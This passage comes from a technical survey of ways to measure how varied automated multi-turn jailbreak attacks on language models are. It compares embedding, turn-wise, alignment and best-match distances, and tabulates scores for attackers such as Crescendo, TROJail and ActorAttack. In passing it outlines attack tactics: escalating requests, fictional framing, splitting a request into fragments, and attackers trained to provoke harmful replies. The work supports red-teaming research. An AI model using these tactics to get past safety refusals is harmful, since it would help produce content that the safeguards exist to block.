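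*PRISM-X* (2026), which compares human users with simulated ones, embeds the user's turns, the assistant's turns and the full conversation separately. It similarly measures distances using only the user's turns, so that the assistant's text doesn't affect them. It joins these turns into one text instead of averaging their vectors. The joined text often exceeds 256 tokens, so *PRISM-X* uses an encoder that accepts 8,191.

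Some stock replies remain even after leaving out the target's turns, because the attacker is often a language model and may refuse to write the attack. Before measuring diversity, Tava therefore discards attacker messages that begin with a stock refusal. Otherwise, refusals could make a set of attacks look more or less alike.

Testers who want to know how the target's behaviour varies should score its replies separately. A combined score can't show whether a low value comes from repetitive attacks or from a target that always refuses in the same words.

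### Encoders trained on dialogue

Researchers have also tried to improve conversation vectors by changing the encoder. Chakraborty and Majumder (2021), in *Deep Embedding of Conversation Segments*, added information about turns and speaker roles to the language model BERT. Their embeddings grouped conversations much more accurately than word-count features that ignored both.

A year later, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dial2vec*, trained an encoder to focus on the parts of a dialogue where the speakers respond to each other. For each real dialogue, they made false ones by keeping one speaker's turns and replacing the other's with random utterances from the whole dataset. Training then worked like this:

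1. The encoder reads the whole dialogue, with markers for each token's turn and speaker, and outputs a vector for every token.
2. The method separates the token vectors by speaker and computes how well each token of one speaker matches each token of the other, ignoring pairs more than ten turns apart.
3. It uses these matches to build a second version of each speaker's vectors, in which the tokens that match the other speaker's words count for more.
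4. Training pulls the two versions together for real dialogues and pushes them apart for false ones.

Greetings and small talk fit almost any partner, so they help little in telling real dialogues from false ones. Liu and colleagues get the final vector by averaging each speaker's token embeddings separately and adding the two averages, so a speaker who talks more doesn't automatically count for more.

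The method was tested on six datasets with 98,879 dialogues in total, labelled by topic, such as hotel booking or films. Purity measures how well clusters of embeddings match the topics. Rank correlation measures whether pairs of dialogues on the same topic have more similar embeddings than pairs on different topics. Mean average precision measures how well a search for similar dialogues finds ones on the same topic. All three scores are out of 100.

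| Method | Purity | Rank correlation | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE, a general sentence encoder, with sentence vectors combined | 64.7 | 28.5 | 45.5 |
| DialogueCSE, a sentence encoder trained on dialogue, with sentence vectors combined | 75.3 | 39.2 | 62.9 |
| Dial2vec, average of all tokens | 83.7 | 47.9 | 76.4 |
| Dial2vec, speaker pooling | 84.0 | 48.2 | 76.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from training, and speaker pooling added only about 0.3 points. Including both speakers also helped little, since the vector for the speaker who opened the dialogue reached a purity of 83.3 on its own.

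These results may not apply to red-teaming, because all three tests reward an encoder for recognising topics, which barely differ between attacks on the same intent. The dialogues were also short, averaging at most 199 words, so they mostly fit the encoder's 512-token limit, while many multi-turn attacks would exceed it.

Other dialogue encoders work on individual messages. *Template-assisted Contrastive Learning of Task-oriented Dialogue Sentence Embeddings* (2023) describes TOD-BERT and DSE, which both predate Dial2vec, as learning from utterances alone. *Dialog2Flow* (2024) learns to group utterances by what they do in the conversation, such as asking for a name or confirming a booking. That could help in comparing strategies, although categories learned from service dialogues may not cover moves such as fictional framing. *Advancing Multi-Party Dialogue Framework with Speaker-ware Contrastive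 Learning* (2025) trains its encoder to give similar embeddings to utterances by the same speaker within a conversation. An encoder trained that way could reflect an attacker's style more than its changes of approach.

Averaging the output of any of these encoders still loses the order of the turns if each turn is encoded alone, but can preserve it if each turn's embedding also depends on the turns before it. *Learning Contextual Retrieval for Robust Conversational Search* (2025) embeds search queries together with the full dialogue so far. However, Burdisso and colleagues knew of no publicly available encoder that embeds every turn in context.

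To represent the sound of a conversation, *S2Dialog* (2026) replaces the average with a recurrent network, which takes the utterance vectors in order and updates an internal state after each one. The final state represents the dialogue. The same design could give A and B different vectors, but only after the network is trained on examples where the order of the turns matters.

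## Comparing conversations at each turn number

Turn-wise diversity keeps the order of the turns, which is lost when they are averaged into one vector. It compares the first message of one conversation with the first message of another, the second with the second, and so on, and then averages the distances. Truncation is rare, as it is with averaged turns.

The formula comes from *TROJail*, a paper presented at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on whole conversations. The main reward depends on how harmful the target's final reply is. Of the two smaller rewards, one penalises messages that trigger a refusal and the other encourages replies that move towards the attacker's intent.

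Some evidence suggests that turn number is a meaningful way to line up attacks. *RL-MTJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, measured how similar the target's replies were to the harmful request at each turn. The similarity rose steadily in successful attacks but often collapsed early in failed ones. It therefore makes sense to compare openings with openings and endings with endings, provided that the attacks move at the same pace.

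### TROJail's formula

Song and colleagues write the score as

diversity = (1/|X|) Σₓ (1/Tₓ) Σₜ [2 / (nₓₜ(nₓₜ − 1))] Σ (1 − cos(eᵢₜ, eⱼₜ)) / 2

Here X is the set of intents, Tₓ is the number of turns for intent x, nₓₜ is the number of attacks on that intent that reach turn t, and eᵢₜ is the embedding of the attacker's message at turn t of attack i. The last sum runs over all pairs of those attacks. From the inside out, the calculation goes like this:

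1. Take two attacks on the same intent and find the cosine distance between the attacker's messages at turn t, ignoring the target's replies.
2. Halve it, so that it runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2.
3. Average over all pairs of attacks that reach turn t.
4. Average over the turns, and then over the intents.

The halving is easy to miss because Xiong and colleagues' earlier version describes the score in words without mentioning it. On HarmBench, Song and colleagues report 0.248 for X-Teaming and 0.135 for ActorAttack, which look like about half the 0.466 and 0.288 that Rahman and colleagues reported for attacker messages. Doubling Song and colleagues' scores gives about 0.50 and 0.27, so the two papers roughly agree, even though they sampled the attacks differently.

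The score also depends on the attacker's sampling temperature. Xiong and colleagues evaluated their attacker at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, so every attempt on an intent should open with the same message. Later messages can differ only if the target's replies do. A fair comparison of two attackers requires sampling both at the same temperature.

### A reversal and a delay get the same score

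The table shows the formula's values for the four example conversations, without the halving, so they are comparable with the values in earlier tables. It stops at the third turn because only D has a fourth.

| Pair | Distance most testers would want | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (reversed order) | Large | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A and C (framing removed) | Large | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
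| A and D (one turn of delay) | Small | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C and D (framing added) | Large | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

A and B are far apart under turn-wise diversity, whereas a plain average of the turns gives them identical vectors. But A and D are as far apart as A and B, so the score doesn't distinguish a reversal from a delay. A and D are also twice as far apart as A and C, even though A and D are nearly the same conversation and A and C use different strategies.

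One extra question near the start is enough to cause this, because it shifts every later message by one turn. Real attackers often add such turns. For example, an attack in which the attacker rephrases a refused message or asks the target to expand on an answer falls one turn behind an otherwise identical attack without that extra turn.

The distances at each turn can be more informative than their average. Across all four conversations, the mean distance is 0.5 at turn 1, 0.67 at turn 2 and 0.83 at turn 3. A tester who publishes these values along with the average can show whether an attacker varies its openings but always finishes the same way, or the reverse.

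### Turns that only some conversations reach

D makes its explicit request at turn 4, which no other attack reaches. The formula divides by zero when a turn has only one attack, so the tester needs a rule for scoring that turn. Leaving the turn out keeps the distance between A and D at 0.67, counting it as 0 lowers the distance to 0.5, and counting it as a complete mismatch raises it to 0.75. The distance can therefore be 50% higher under one rule than under another, even though the messages are the same.

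Another problem is that the average gives too much weight to pairs from turns that only a few attacks reach. If ten attacks share an intent and only two of them last until turn 5, turn 1 has 45 pairs and turn 5 has one. Both turns count equally in the average, so the single pair at turn 5 has as much influence as all 45 pairs at turn 1 together.

The longest attacks are also a biased sample, because many attackers stop as soon as they succeed. *SEMA-Auto* describes an attacker that decides when to stop. On AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful requests, its successful attacks took a median of two turns, while its failed ones averaged 5.5. From about the fourth turn on, a turn-wise score for this attacker would mostly compare failed attacks with each other. A harder target would produce more of these late turns, which could change the score even if the attacker itself did not change.

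Attackers with different turn limits are hard to compare for the same reason. Song and colleagues capped X-Teaming at three turns, while SEMA plans up to seven. If attacks on one intent become more alike as they approach the same request, longer attacks will score lower on diversity because their average includes more late turns. The tester can reduce this problem by comparing only the turns that nearly all attacks reach, but this leaves out the end of longer attacks.

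### Variety inside one conversation

The within-conversation score in *SEMA-Auto*, called cross-turn diversity, has a similar name but a different purpose. For a conversation of T attacker turns, the formula is

cross-turn diversity = [2 / (T(T − 1))] Σ (1 − cos(eⱼ, eₖ))

The sum runs over all pairs of turns, and the attacker's score is the average over its conversations. Attacks that end after one message have no pairs, so they drop out.

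The measure is meant to detect an attacker that repeats one framing turn after turn. For example, before training, the model behind SEMA-Auto tended to send almost the same message throughout a conversation.

Cross-turn diversity never compares one conversation with another, so a hundred copies of conversation A would have a cross-turn diversity of 1, the highest value that perpendicular messages allow. Their turn-wise diversity would be 0. If three attacks each repeat a single message, one sending only N, another only F and the third only R, their cross-turn diversity is 0 and their turn-wise diversity is 1 before halving.

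Even within one conversation, a high score doesn't always mean the tactics are varied. The attack with the highest average on AdvBench, 0.809, was Jigsaw Puzzle, which splits the request into fragments of a few characters and sends one per turn. The fragments have little meaning on their own, so their embeddings are far apart, but the attack uses the same trick every time. FITD had the lowest score, 0.213, because it makes each message only slightly riskier than the last, as many multi-turn attacks are meant to do.

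The two measures can also rank attackers differently. On AdvBench, ActorAttack had higher cross-turn diversity than TROJail (0.414 against 0.310), but Song and colleagues found lower turn-wise diversity for ActorAttack (0.162 against 0.243). ActorAttack seems to vary its messages more than TROJail within an attack and less between attacks, although the two papers used different encoders and settings.

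Cross-turn diversity also helps estimate how much a delay can inflate the turn-wise score. When one attack is a copy of another with an extra opening turn, the turn-wise formula compares each message with the one before it in the same attack, so the score depends on how different neighbouring messages are.

Crescendo's cross-turn diversity on AdvBench was 0.427. If its neighbouring messages are as far apart as any other pair, a copy of a conversation delayed by one turn would be about 0.43 from the original, or 0.21 after halving. Delayed copies of one attack could therefore score almost as high as Crescendo's real attacks, whose measured turn-wise diversity was 0.221. The 0.21 figure is probably an overestimate, because Crescendo builds each message on the previous reply, which should make neighbouring messages more alike than distant ones. The usual remedy is to align the conversations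 before comparing them.

### Comparing attacks across intents

TROJail's formula only compares attacks that share an intent, so it doesn't penalise an attacker for reusing the same ten good templates for every request. Song and colleagues added a version that pools all attacks at each turn number, whatever their intent, to measure how much the attacker varies its script across a whole benchmark.

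Pooling has the opposite weakness. Most pairs then differ in topic, so an attacker could get a high score by pasting different requests into one template. With ten intents and ten attacks on each, a turn has 4,950 pairs, and only 450 of them share an intent. With all 520 AdvBench intents and ten attacks on each, only about one pair in 578 would.

To deal with this, Song and colleagues also calculated both versions after removing information about the intent from the embeddings. They used a method called LEACE, which works like this:

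1. Collect the embeddings of all the attackers' messages and label each one with its intent.
2. Find the directions in embedding space along which the average embedding differs from one intent to another.
3. Remove the variation along those directions, changing the embeddings as little as possible, so that every intent ends up with the same average.
4. Calculate the cosine distances from what is left.

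After step 3, no linear classifier can recover the intent from the vector. A linear classifier predicts a label from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The method doesn't rewrite the messages.

Song and colleagues tested ten attackers, with ten attacks per intent, on AdvBench and on 159 intents from HarmBench. They used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the encoder. The table shows the AdvBench scores of seven of the attackers, with distances halved. CoFiBreak is the attacker that Song and colleagues trained themselves.

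| Attacker | Within intents | Within, intent removed | Across intents | Across, intent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.0676 | 0.0045 | 0.3049 | 0.0042 |
| ActorAttack | 0.1620 | 0.1343 | 0.3648 | 0.2103 |
| Crescendo | 0.2210 | 0.2361 | 0.4079 | 0.2587 |
| X-Teaming | 0.2672 | 0.2119 | 0.3830 | 0.2087 |
| TROJail | 0.2432 | 0.3500 | 0.3933 | 0.3402 |
| SEMA | 0.1034 | 0.1432 | 0.3378 | 0.1741 |
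| CoFiBreak | 0.2735 | 0.3438 | 0.3723 | 0.3633 |

ADV-LLM shows most clearly why the intent should be removed. It sends a single message, and its attacks on any one intent are nearly identical. Its diversity score across intents is still 0.3049, three-quarters of Crescendo's, because the requests differ. Removing the intent lowers the score to 0.0042. On HarmBench the score drops less, from 0.3083 to 0.0889, but ADV-LLM still ranks last by a wide margin.

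The across-intent scores are of little use unless the intent is removed. All ten attackers score between 0.30 and 0.41 on AdvBench, so an attacker that barely varies looks almost as diverse as the rest. Song and colleagues recommend the scores with the intent removed, but use the across-intent scores for their main results.

### Why removing the intent changes the ranking

Within intents, X-Teaming scores higher than TROJail before the removal (0.2672 against 0.2432) and much lower afterwards (0.2119 against 0.3500). The order also reverses on HarmBench, where X-Teaming scores 0.2476 against TROJail's 0.2190 before the removal and 0.2955 against 0.3715 afterwards. The reversal may seem odd, since every pair in a within-intent score already shares its intent.

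Sharing an intent doesn't cancel its effect on cosine distance. Suppose each message has an embedding of length 1, made up of a part common to all messages on that intent and a perpendicular part of its own. If the common part has squared length m, then

distance between messages = (1 − m) × distance between their own parts

With m = 0.3, two messages whose own parts are perpendicular are 0.7 apart, and removing the common part raises the distance to 1. An attacker whose messages stay close to the intent has a larger m, so the common part lowers its score more. Removing it raises TROJail's score on AdvBench by 44 percent, as this model predicts for an m of about 0.31.

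The model can't explain why X-Teaming's score falls, because removing a common part can only increase distances. Some of the variation between X-Teaming's messages must have been in the directions that LEACE removed. Those directions separate all the intents in the benchmark, so they also capture smaller differences in subject. For example, if one attack on a fraud intent is mostly about banking and another is mostly about computer security, LEACE can remove much of the difference between them.

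Such differences could easily determine the ranking. In Song and colleagues' test of shared intent against shared strategy, changing only the strategy lowered average cosine similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing only the intent lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37.

Before the removal, X-Teaming's lead over TROJail on AdvBench is 0.024, or 0.048 without the halving. That is less than the effect of one change of strategy and about a sixth of the smallest effect of a change of intent. X-Teaming could have this lead even if it varied its strategies less than TROJail, as long as its conversations moved between subjects slightly more.

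This explanation is likely, but the test doesn't prove it. The test used single messages and two larger encoders, so the proportions may be different for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. X-Teaming's three-turn cap may also have affected its score, but the cap was the same before and after the removal, so it can't explain the reversal by itself.

### What the removal leaves behind, and what it takes away

LEACE only removes linear information, and Song and colleagues warn that nonlinear or finer-grained information about the intent may remain. For example, suppose v and w are perpendicular vectors. Half the messages on one intent have the embedding v and half have −v, while half the messages on another intent have w and half have −w. The embeddings for each intent average to zero, so LEACE finds nothing to remove. But the cosine distances still show which messages share an intent, because messages on the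 same intent are either 0 or 2 apart and messages on different intents are always 1 apart.

The method can also remove too much. Separating C intents can take up to C − 1 directions, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has only 384 dimensions. HarmBench's 159 intents can take at most 158, but AdvBench's 520 could take all 384. Removing all of them would give every message the same vector. The scores show that this didn't happen, but Song and colleagues don't report how many directions they removed.

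A difference of this kind might explain why removing the intent raised the within-intent score of all ten attackers on HarmBench but lowered the score of six on AdvBench. LEACE leaves the overall average of the embeddings in place, so the more of the other variation it removes, the more alike the vectors become. The AdvBench scores are therefore harder to interpret than the HarmBench ones, and it would be unwise to compare scores between the two benchmarks.

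Song and colleagues fitted one map to all the attackers' messages together and applied it to each attacker. This treats the attackers equally, but each score then depends on which other attackers are in the comparison, so adding another attacker and refitting the map would change every score. The map equalises the intents' averages only for the pooled messages, so any one attacker's messages may still contain some linear information about the intent.

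Removing the intent can also hide part of the escalation in a multi-turn attack, because how openly the messages state the intent changes as the attack escalates. In an extreme case, an explicit request with its intent removed might look like any other plain question, so that R becomes N. Conversations A and B would then both be N, F, N, and the distance between them would fall from 0.67 to 0, while A and D would still be 0.67 apart. Real embeddings would probably keep some trace of the request, but a tester interested in escalation should look at the scores with and without the removal.

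CoFiBreak's own results need some caution because its training rewards something close to what the score measures. Among attacks that succeed well enough, it gives a higher reward to those whose embeddings, with the intent removed, are far from those of other attacks on the same intent and of earlier attacks stored during training. The reward differs from the turn-wise score in that it uses a different encoder and embeds all the attacker's turns as one text. Most of the other attackers had no such training. SEMA, for example, was trained only to succeed.

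In an experiment on 30 HarmBench intents, CoFiBreak had a within-intent diversity of 0.2594 when trained with the embedding reward, 0.2201 when the reward did not remove the intent, and 0.1770 without the reward. These diversity scores do not remove the intent. The reward made the attacks more varied by this measure, even under another encoder. This does not establish that the attacks differ in strategy, which Song and colleagues examine by labelling and counting strategies.

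The same experiment shows that turn-wise diversity does not measure attack success, so choosing an attacker by this score alone can favor one that fails more often. When Song and colleagues gave the diversity rewards to unsuccessful attacks too, diversity rose to 0.3214, the highest value in that comparison, but first-attempt success fell from 66.7 to 41.3 percent.

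## Aligning two conversations as sequences

If a tester compares messages by turn number, one extra question near the start makes conversations A and D look as different as A and its reversal. Alignment avoids this by matching the turns of one conversation to those of the other before measuring distance. Three ways to match turns are edit distance, dynamic time warping and best-match scoring, which differ in whether they respect the order of the turns and in how much a turn without a counterpart adds to the distance. All three match the messages themselves, whereas the ConDynS method aligns written descriptions of a conversation's patterns.

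### Edit distance

Edit distance comes from spell-checking and genetics. It is the lowest total cost of turning one sequence into another by inserting, deleting and substituting items. Lavi, Rabinovich and colleagues (2021), in *We've had this conversation before*, adapted it to conversations by treating each message as an item and basing the cost of a substitution on embeddings. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i messages of one conversation and the first j of the other, then

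d(i, j) = min { d(i − 1, j) + 1, d(i, j − 1) + 1, d(i − 1, j − 1) + α(1 − cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)) }

The three options are deleting message uᵢ, inserting message vⱼ, and substituting vⱼ for uᵢ. The calculation starts from d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j and fills in a table up to the full length of both conversations. Substituting a message from a different speaker adds infinite distance, so customers' messages only match customers' messages.

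The factor α determines when two messages are too different to match. Deleting one message and inserting another adds 2 to the edit distance, so if α is 1, a substitution always adds less, however unrelated the messages are. Two conversations of equal length would then be matched turn by turn, which alignment is supposed to avoid. Lavi and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5 and chose 2.2 for one dataset and 2.7 for another.

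With α = 2.2, substituting one message for a different one in the four example conversations adds 2.2 to the distance, which is always more than deleting one and inserting the other. A and B are 4 apart, because only one message can stay in place. A and C are 2 apart, and A and D are 1 apart, because D needs only one insertion. Most testers would want this order. But C and D are also 1 apart, although D adds a fictional framing to C and only a neutral question to A, because every insertion adds the same amount whatever the message contains.

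Lavi and colleagues suggest giving small talk less weight. If inserting a neutral question added 0.2 to the distance and inserting a framing message still added 1, A and D would be 0.2 apart and C and D would be 1 apart. The tester would then need a way to decide which messages are neutral.

The value of α also needs retuning for attacks. In Song and colleagues' measurements, attacks on the same intent had an average cosine distance of about 0.3 if they shared a strategy and 0.35 to 0.45 if they didn't. At α = 2.2, substituting a message with one that uses a different strategy would add at most about 1 to the distance between the conversations, so the algorithm would still match the two messages. An α of about 5.7 would prevent all matches between different strategies, but above about 6.7 even messages with the same strategy would no longer match. These thresholds are based on averages, and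 individual messages vary, so there may be no α that separates strategies cleanly.

Lavi and colleagues tested the method on customer-service dialogues. Their reference was a second edit distance, calculated on human-made labels such as "request" or "offer" instead of on the text. On dialogues about events, their method correlated with this reference at 0.540, compared with 0.265 for averaged sentence embeddings. On a technical-support forum, the figures were 0.301 and 0.031. Dropping the same-speaker rule made almost no difference on the first dataset but lowered the correlation on the second to 0.267. The comparison favours edit distance somewhat, because the reference is itself an edit distance and they chose α to maximise the correlation with it, though on separate conversations.

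Their second test is more convincing. For 500 cases where edit distance and averaging disagreed, they showed people an anchor conversation and two others, and asked which of the two was more similar to the anchor. In the 229 cases where at least four of five annotators made the same choice, edit distance matched that choice 73.3 percent of the time. The two methods agree on about 68 percent of random cases, so the advantage applies to the remaining third. In more than half of the 500 disputed cases, fewer than four annotators made the same choice.

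### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping lets one message match several consecutive messages in the other conversation, rather than allowing insertions or deletions. Cuturi, Vert and colleagues (2006), in *A kernel for time series based on global alignments*, explain that gaps suit mutations in proteins, while repeats suit speech, where one speaker may hold a vowel longer than another.

If c(i, j) is the cosine distance between message i and message j, the total cost of the best match so far is

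Γ(i, j) = c(i, j) + min { Γ(i − 1, j), Γ(i, j − 1), Γ(i − 1, j − 1) }

with Γ(0, 0) = 0. Here is the completed table for A (rows) and D (columns):

| | N | N | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **F** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **R** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom right cell is the distance. It is 0 because A's single neutral question matches both of D's, and the other messages then match exactly.

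Longer conversations have more pairs of messages, which increases the total distance, so Burdisso and colleagues divide the total by the number of pairs on the best path. For A and B, time warping must pair the two first messages and the two last messages, and each of these pairs adds 1 to the total. The third pair, the framing messages in the middle, adds 0, so the distance is 2/3, or 0.67. Requiring the first and last messages to pair is reasonable for attacks that end with the request, but it increases the distance when one attack stops early.

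The amount an extra turn adds to the distance now depends on its content. D's extra neutral question adds nothing when D is compared with A, while its framing message adds 1 to the total when D is compared with C, which gives a distance of 0.25 after division. But a message that repeats its neighbour adds nothing however often it appears, so an attack that asks the same neutral question 20 times before the framing would still be at distance 0 from A. A tester who wants to keep delayed copies in the collection may therefore prefer edit distance. With real messages, the second neutral question would be worded differently, so it would add a small amount instead of zero.

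Dividing by path length causes a minor problem when the best paths differ in length. A and C have several best paths with the same total of 1, some with three matches and some with four, so the distance is either 0.33 or 0.25 depending on which path the program returns. Real embeddings rarely tie exactly, but two paths with almost the same total can still have different lengths. The values below use the shortest of the best paths.

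### Best-match scoring

Burdisso and colleagues also propose FlowScore, which drops the order constraint. Each turn simply matches the most similar turn anywhere in the other conversation. For conversations of n and m turns, with S(i, j) as the cosine similarity of turn i and turn j, the calculation is:

1. P = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ S(i, j), the average best match for the first conversation's turns.
2. R = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ S(i, j), the same for the second conversation's turns.
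3. distance = 1 − 2PR/(P + R)

Two of A's three turns have an exact match in C, so P is 2/3. Every turn in C has an exact match in A, so R is 1. The harmonic mean of P and R is 0.8, so the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A, B and D all contain the same kinds of message, so the distance between any two is 0.

The table compares the three methods, with edit distance divided by the total number of turns in the two conversations, its maximum possible value, to put it on the same scale.

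| Pair | Distance most testers would want | Edit distance | Time warping | FlowScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (reversed order) | Large | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A and C (framing removed) | Large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| A and D (one turn of delay) | Small | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| C and D (framing added) | Large | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Time warping does best on this example. FlowScore detects the missing framing but can't distinguish an attack from the same turns in reverse order. Embeddings that reflected each turn's context would make FlowScore sensitive to order, but Burdisso and colleagues had no such embeddings to test.

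FlowScore may also make longer conversations look more alike. Each turn has more candidate matches in a longer conversation, so its best match tends to be closer even when the two conversations are unrelated.

### DialFork: a test with a known order of similarity

It is hard to test a distance between conversations because nobody knows the right answer for two arbitrary ones. Burdisso and colleagues solved this by building dialogues whose order of similarity is known in advance:

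1. Two copies of a language model, Gemma 4 31B, play a customer and an agent. The agent follows a written procedure, such as the steps for booking a hotel room.
2. A program runs the same dialogue again from the same random seed, which reproduces the opening apart from occasional small changes in wording.
3. At one of four evenly spaced points, the program gives the agent a hidden instruction to deviate from the procedure for the rest of the dialogue.
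4. The earlier the deviation starts, the less of the original dialogue remains. The four reruns should therefore rank from least to most similar to the original.

The hidden instruction is one of four types: the agent switches to another task's procedure, gets the steps wrong (such as by skipping or repeating some), pursues a different goal, or keeps to the procedure but adds a rule such as confirming every detail. Each of the 2,134 original dialogues has 16 reruns, one for each combination of the four types and four starting points. The whole collection has 36,278 dialogues, covering 24 tasks in 12 areas such as banking, travel and medical appointments.

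Thirty annotators checked whether the construction had worked in 428 of the dialogues. Before learning how a dialogue was made, they rated from 0 to 100 how well the agent followed the procedure. For the first three types, the average rating rose from 14 for the earliest deviation to 19, 41 and 58 for later ones, and was 94 for the originals. When told the hidden instruction, they confirmed that the agent had carried it out in 91 percent of the reruns, compared with 8 percent of the originals, for which they were given a false instruction. They located the start of the deviation within one turn of the true point in 77 percent of confirmed cases, and judged that the agent had at least mostly followed the procedure before that point in 95 percent.

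The added rule is the exception, because its ratings rose only from 59 to 70. People therefore hardly noticed the order that counts as correct in the benchmark.

In the main test, a method ranks the four reruns by their distance from the original. Burdisso and colleagues score each ranking with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order and averages 0 for random orders. A correlation of 0.84 means about 92 percent of pairs of reruns are in the right order, and 0.74 means about 87 percent. The table shows the averages over all four types.

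| Encoder | Full transcript | Mean pooling of turns | Time warping | FlowScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.675 | 0.759 | 0.742 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.519 | 0.648 | 0.722 | 0.812 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.623 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.843 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.711 | 0.748 | 0.727 | 0.845 |
| Dialog2Flow | 0.747 | 0.762 | 0.742 | 0.834 |
| DSE | 0.704 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.833 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.676 | 0.739 | 0.721 | 0.835 |

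FlowScore is clearly best with every encoder, and full-transcript embedding is worst with six of the seven. Truncation probably isn't the main reason for the poor full-transcript results, because the dialogues average only about 255 words and Qwen3-Embedding, which accepts long texts, has the lowest score. The choice of encoder also matters much less for FlowScore than for full-transcript embedding.

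Reruns tend to be longer than the originals (about 21 turns versus 16), so a method might do well just by detecting length. But ranking the reruns by the difference in number of turns gives a correlation of only 0.126, and ranking them by the difference in number of words gives 0.223. Another control, which counts how many opening turns the two dialogues share word for word, gives a correlation of 0.682. That is higher than the correlation from full-transcript embedding with four of the seven encoders.

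### Why order did not explain the gain

These results suggest that a distance can work well without following the order of a conversation. FlowScore ignores order, and time warping, which respects it, beats mean pooling with only two of the seven encoders. FlowScore's advantage therefore seems to come from comparing turns individually and matching each one to the closest turn in the other conversation.

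The pattern holds even for the reruns where the agent gets the steps wrong. Time warping scores between 0.698 and 0.738 on these, and FlowScore between 0.789 and 0.815. This is not so surprising, because skipping or repeating steps changes which messages appear as well as their order, and the customer reacts with new messages. DialFork has no dialogues like A and B, which contain the same messages in a different order, so we can't use it to measure how much is lost by ignoring order.

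The shared openings may also favour FlowScore. Every copied turn matches the original perfectly, so part of the score is effectively a count of copied turns. FlowScore does better than the control that counts them directly, so it must also use other information. But two independently written attacks wouldn't usually share a long opening word for word, so FlowScore's lead could be smaller on such pairs.

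Burdisso and colleagues also pooled the annotated reruns from different dialogues and types, and correlated each rerun's distance from its original with how far people thought it deviated from the procedure. Among the embedding methods, mean pooling had the highest correlation, 0.67, and FlowScore had the lowest, 0.58. The researchers point out that this doesn't rank the methods on the main test, because the pooled reruns also differ in the kind of deviation. The result is still some reason for caution when measuring diversity, because a mean pairwise distance combines distances from many different pairs, and a given distance should mean much the same thing in each. The main test doesn't check this, since it only requires the right order among four reruns of one dialogue.

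One language model wrote all of these simulated customer service dialogues, and the original follows a fixed procedure. Attacks on one intent have no such procedure, and their messages are closer to each other in topic than a hotel booking is to an apartment search. DialFork is therefore good evidence for comparing turns separately instead of embedding a whole transcript, but weak evidence about which alignment method best separates escalation paths.

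Burdisso and colleagues also compared whole sets of dialogues. One of their methods, FlowKL, groups messages by function, learns how often each group follows another in the originals, and measures how far a second set departs from those transitions. FlowKL ranked sets of reruns with an average correlation of 0.882, similar to two existing methods based on pairs of consecutive turns (0.913 and 0.878). When the agent got the steps wrong, FlowKL scored highest, at 0.903 against 0.792 and 0.764. A related model, which uses the two preceding turns, located the start of a deviation to within about two turns on average and raised false alarms on 12 to 16 percent of the originals. A tester could use FlowKL to check whether two attackers' conversations unfold differently, but it doesn't measure the variety within one attacker's set.

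### The cost of comparing every pair

With one unit-length vector per conversation, a program can find the average similarity without comparing any pairs, because the average over all n² ordered pairs equals the squared length of the average vector. Alignment has no such shortcut, so the program must build a separate table for each pair. Two five-turn conversations require 25 comparisons between messages rather than one comparison between vectors.

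The encoder is still the slowest part if the program runs it again for every pair. Lavi and colleagues measured nearly 200 milliseconds per pair that way, and 5 to 6 milliseconds after storing each message's embedding. A set of 1,000 attacks has 499,500 pairs, which would take nearly 28 hours without stored embeddings and 42 to 50 minutes with them. Comparing attacks only within an intent greatly reduces the number of pairs. Ten attacks on each of HarmBench's 159 intents make 7,155 pairs, which would take less than a minute with stored embeddings.

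Attacks that try different continuations of the same opening form a branching structure, so they can share part of the calculation. Mirtaheri, Varghese and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Task-Oriented Dialogue Flows*, extended the conversation edit distance to compare a dialogue with a branching graph of possible conversations. When two paths in the graph begin the same way, their program calculates that part of the table once and continues separately from the branching point.

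Their distance measures how poorly a dialogue matches the closest path in the graph. With a graph for hotel bookings, one version of this distance averaged 0.08 for hotel-booking dialogues and 0.59 for dialogues on other tasks. The gap is large partly because the program had built the graph from hotel-booking dialogues in the same collection. With a graph of known escalation paths, a tester could use this distance to flag attacks that don't resemble any of them.

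### From a matrix of distances to a diversity score

The simplest single score is the mean distance over all pairs. For the four example conversations, it is 0.44 with edit distance, 0.50 with time warping and only 0.09 with FlowScore, which treats A, B and D as copies. The mean is defined for any set of distances, but it handles duplicates poorly.

The Vendi score handles duplicates better, but its similarity matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, as *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) notes. The score uses the logarithms of the eigenvalues, which are undefined for negative values. Cosine similarities always meet this condition when each conversation is embedded as a single vector, but similarities from alignment may not.

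The example already contains a violation. Time warping puts A and D at distance 0, so their similarity is 1. If they were vectors of length 1, they would have to be the same vector and therefore equally similar to C. But A's similarity to C is 0.67 and D's is 0.75. The determinant of the similarity matrix for A, C and D is

−(0.75 − 0.67)² ≈ −0.007

A negative determinant means at least one eigenvalue is negative. FlowScore fails in the same way, with similarities to C of 0.80 for A and 0.86 for D.

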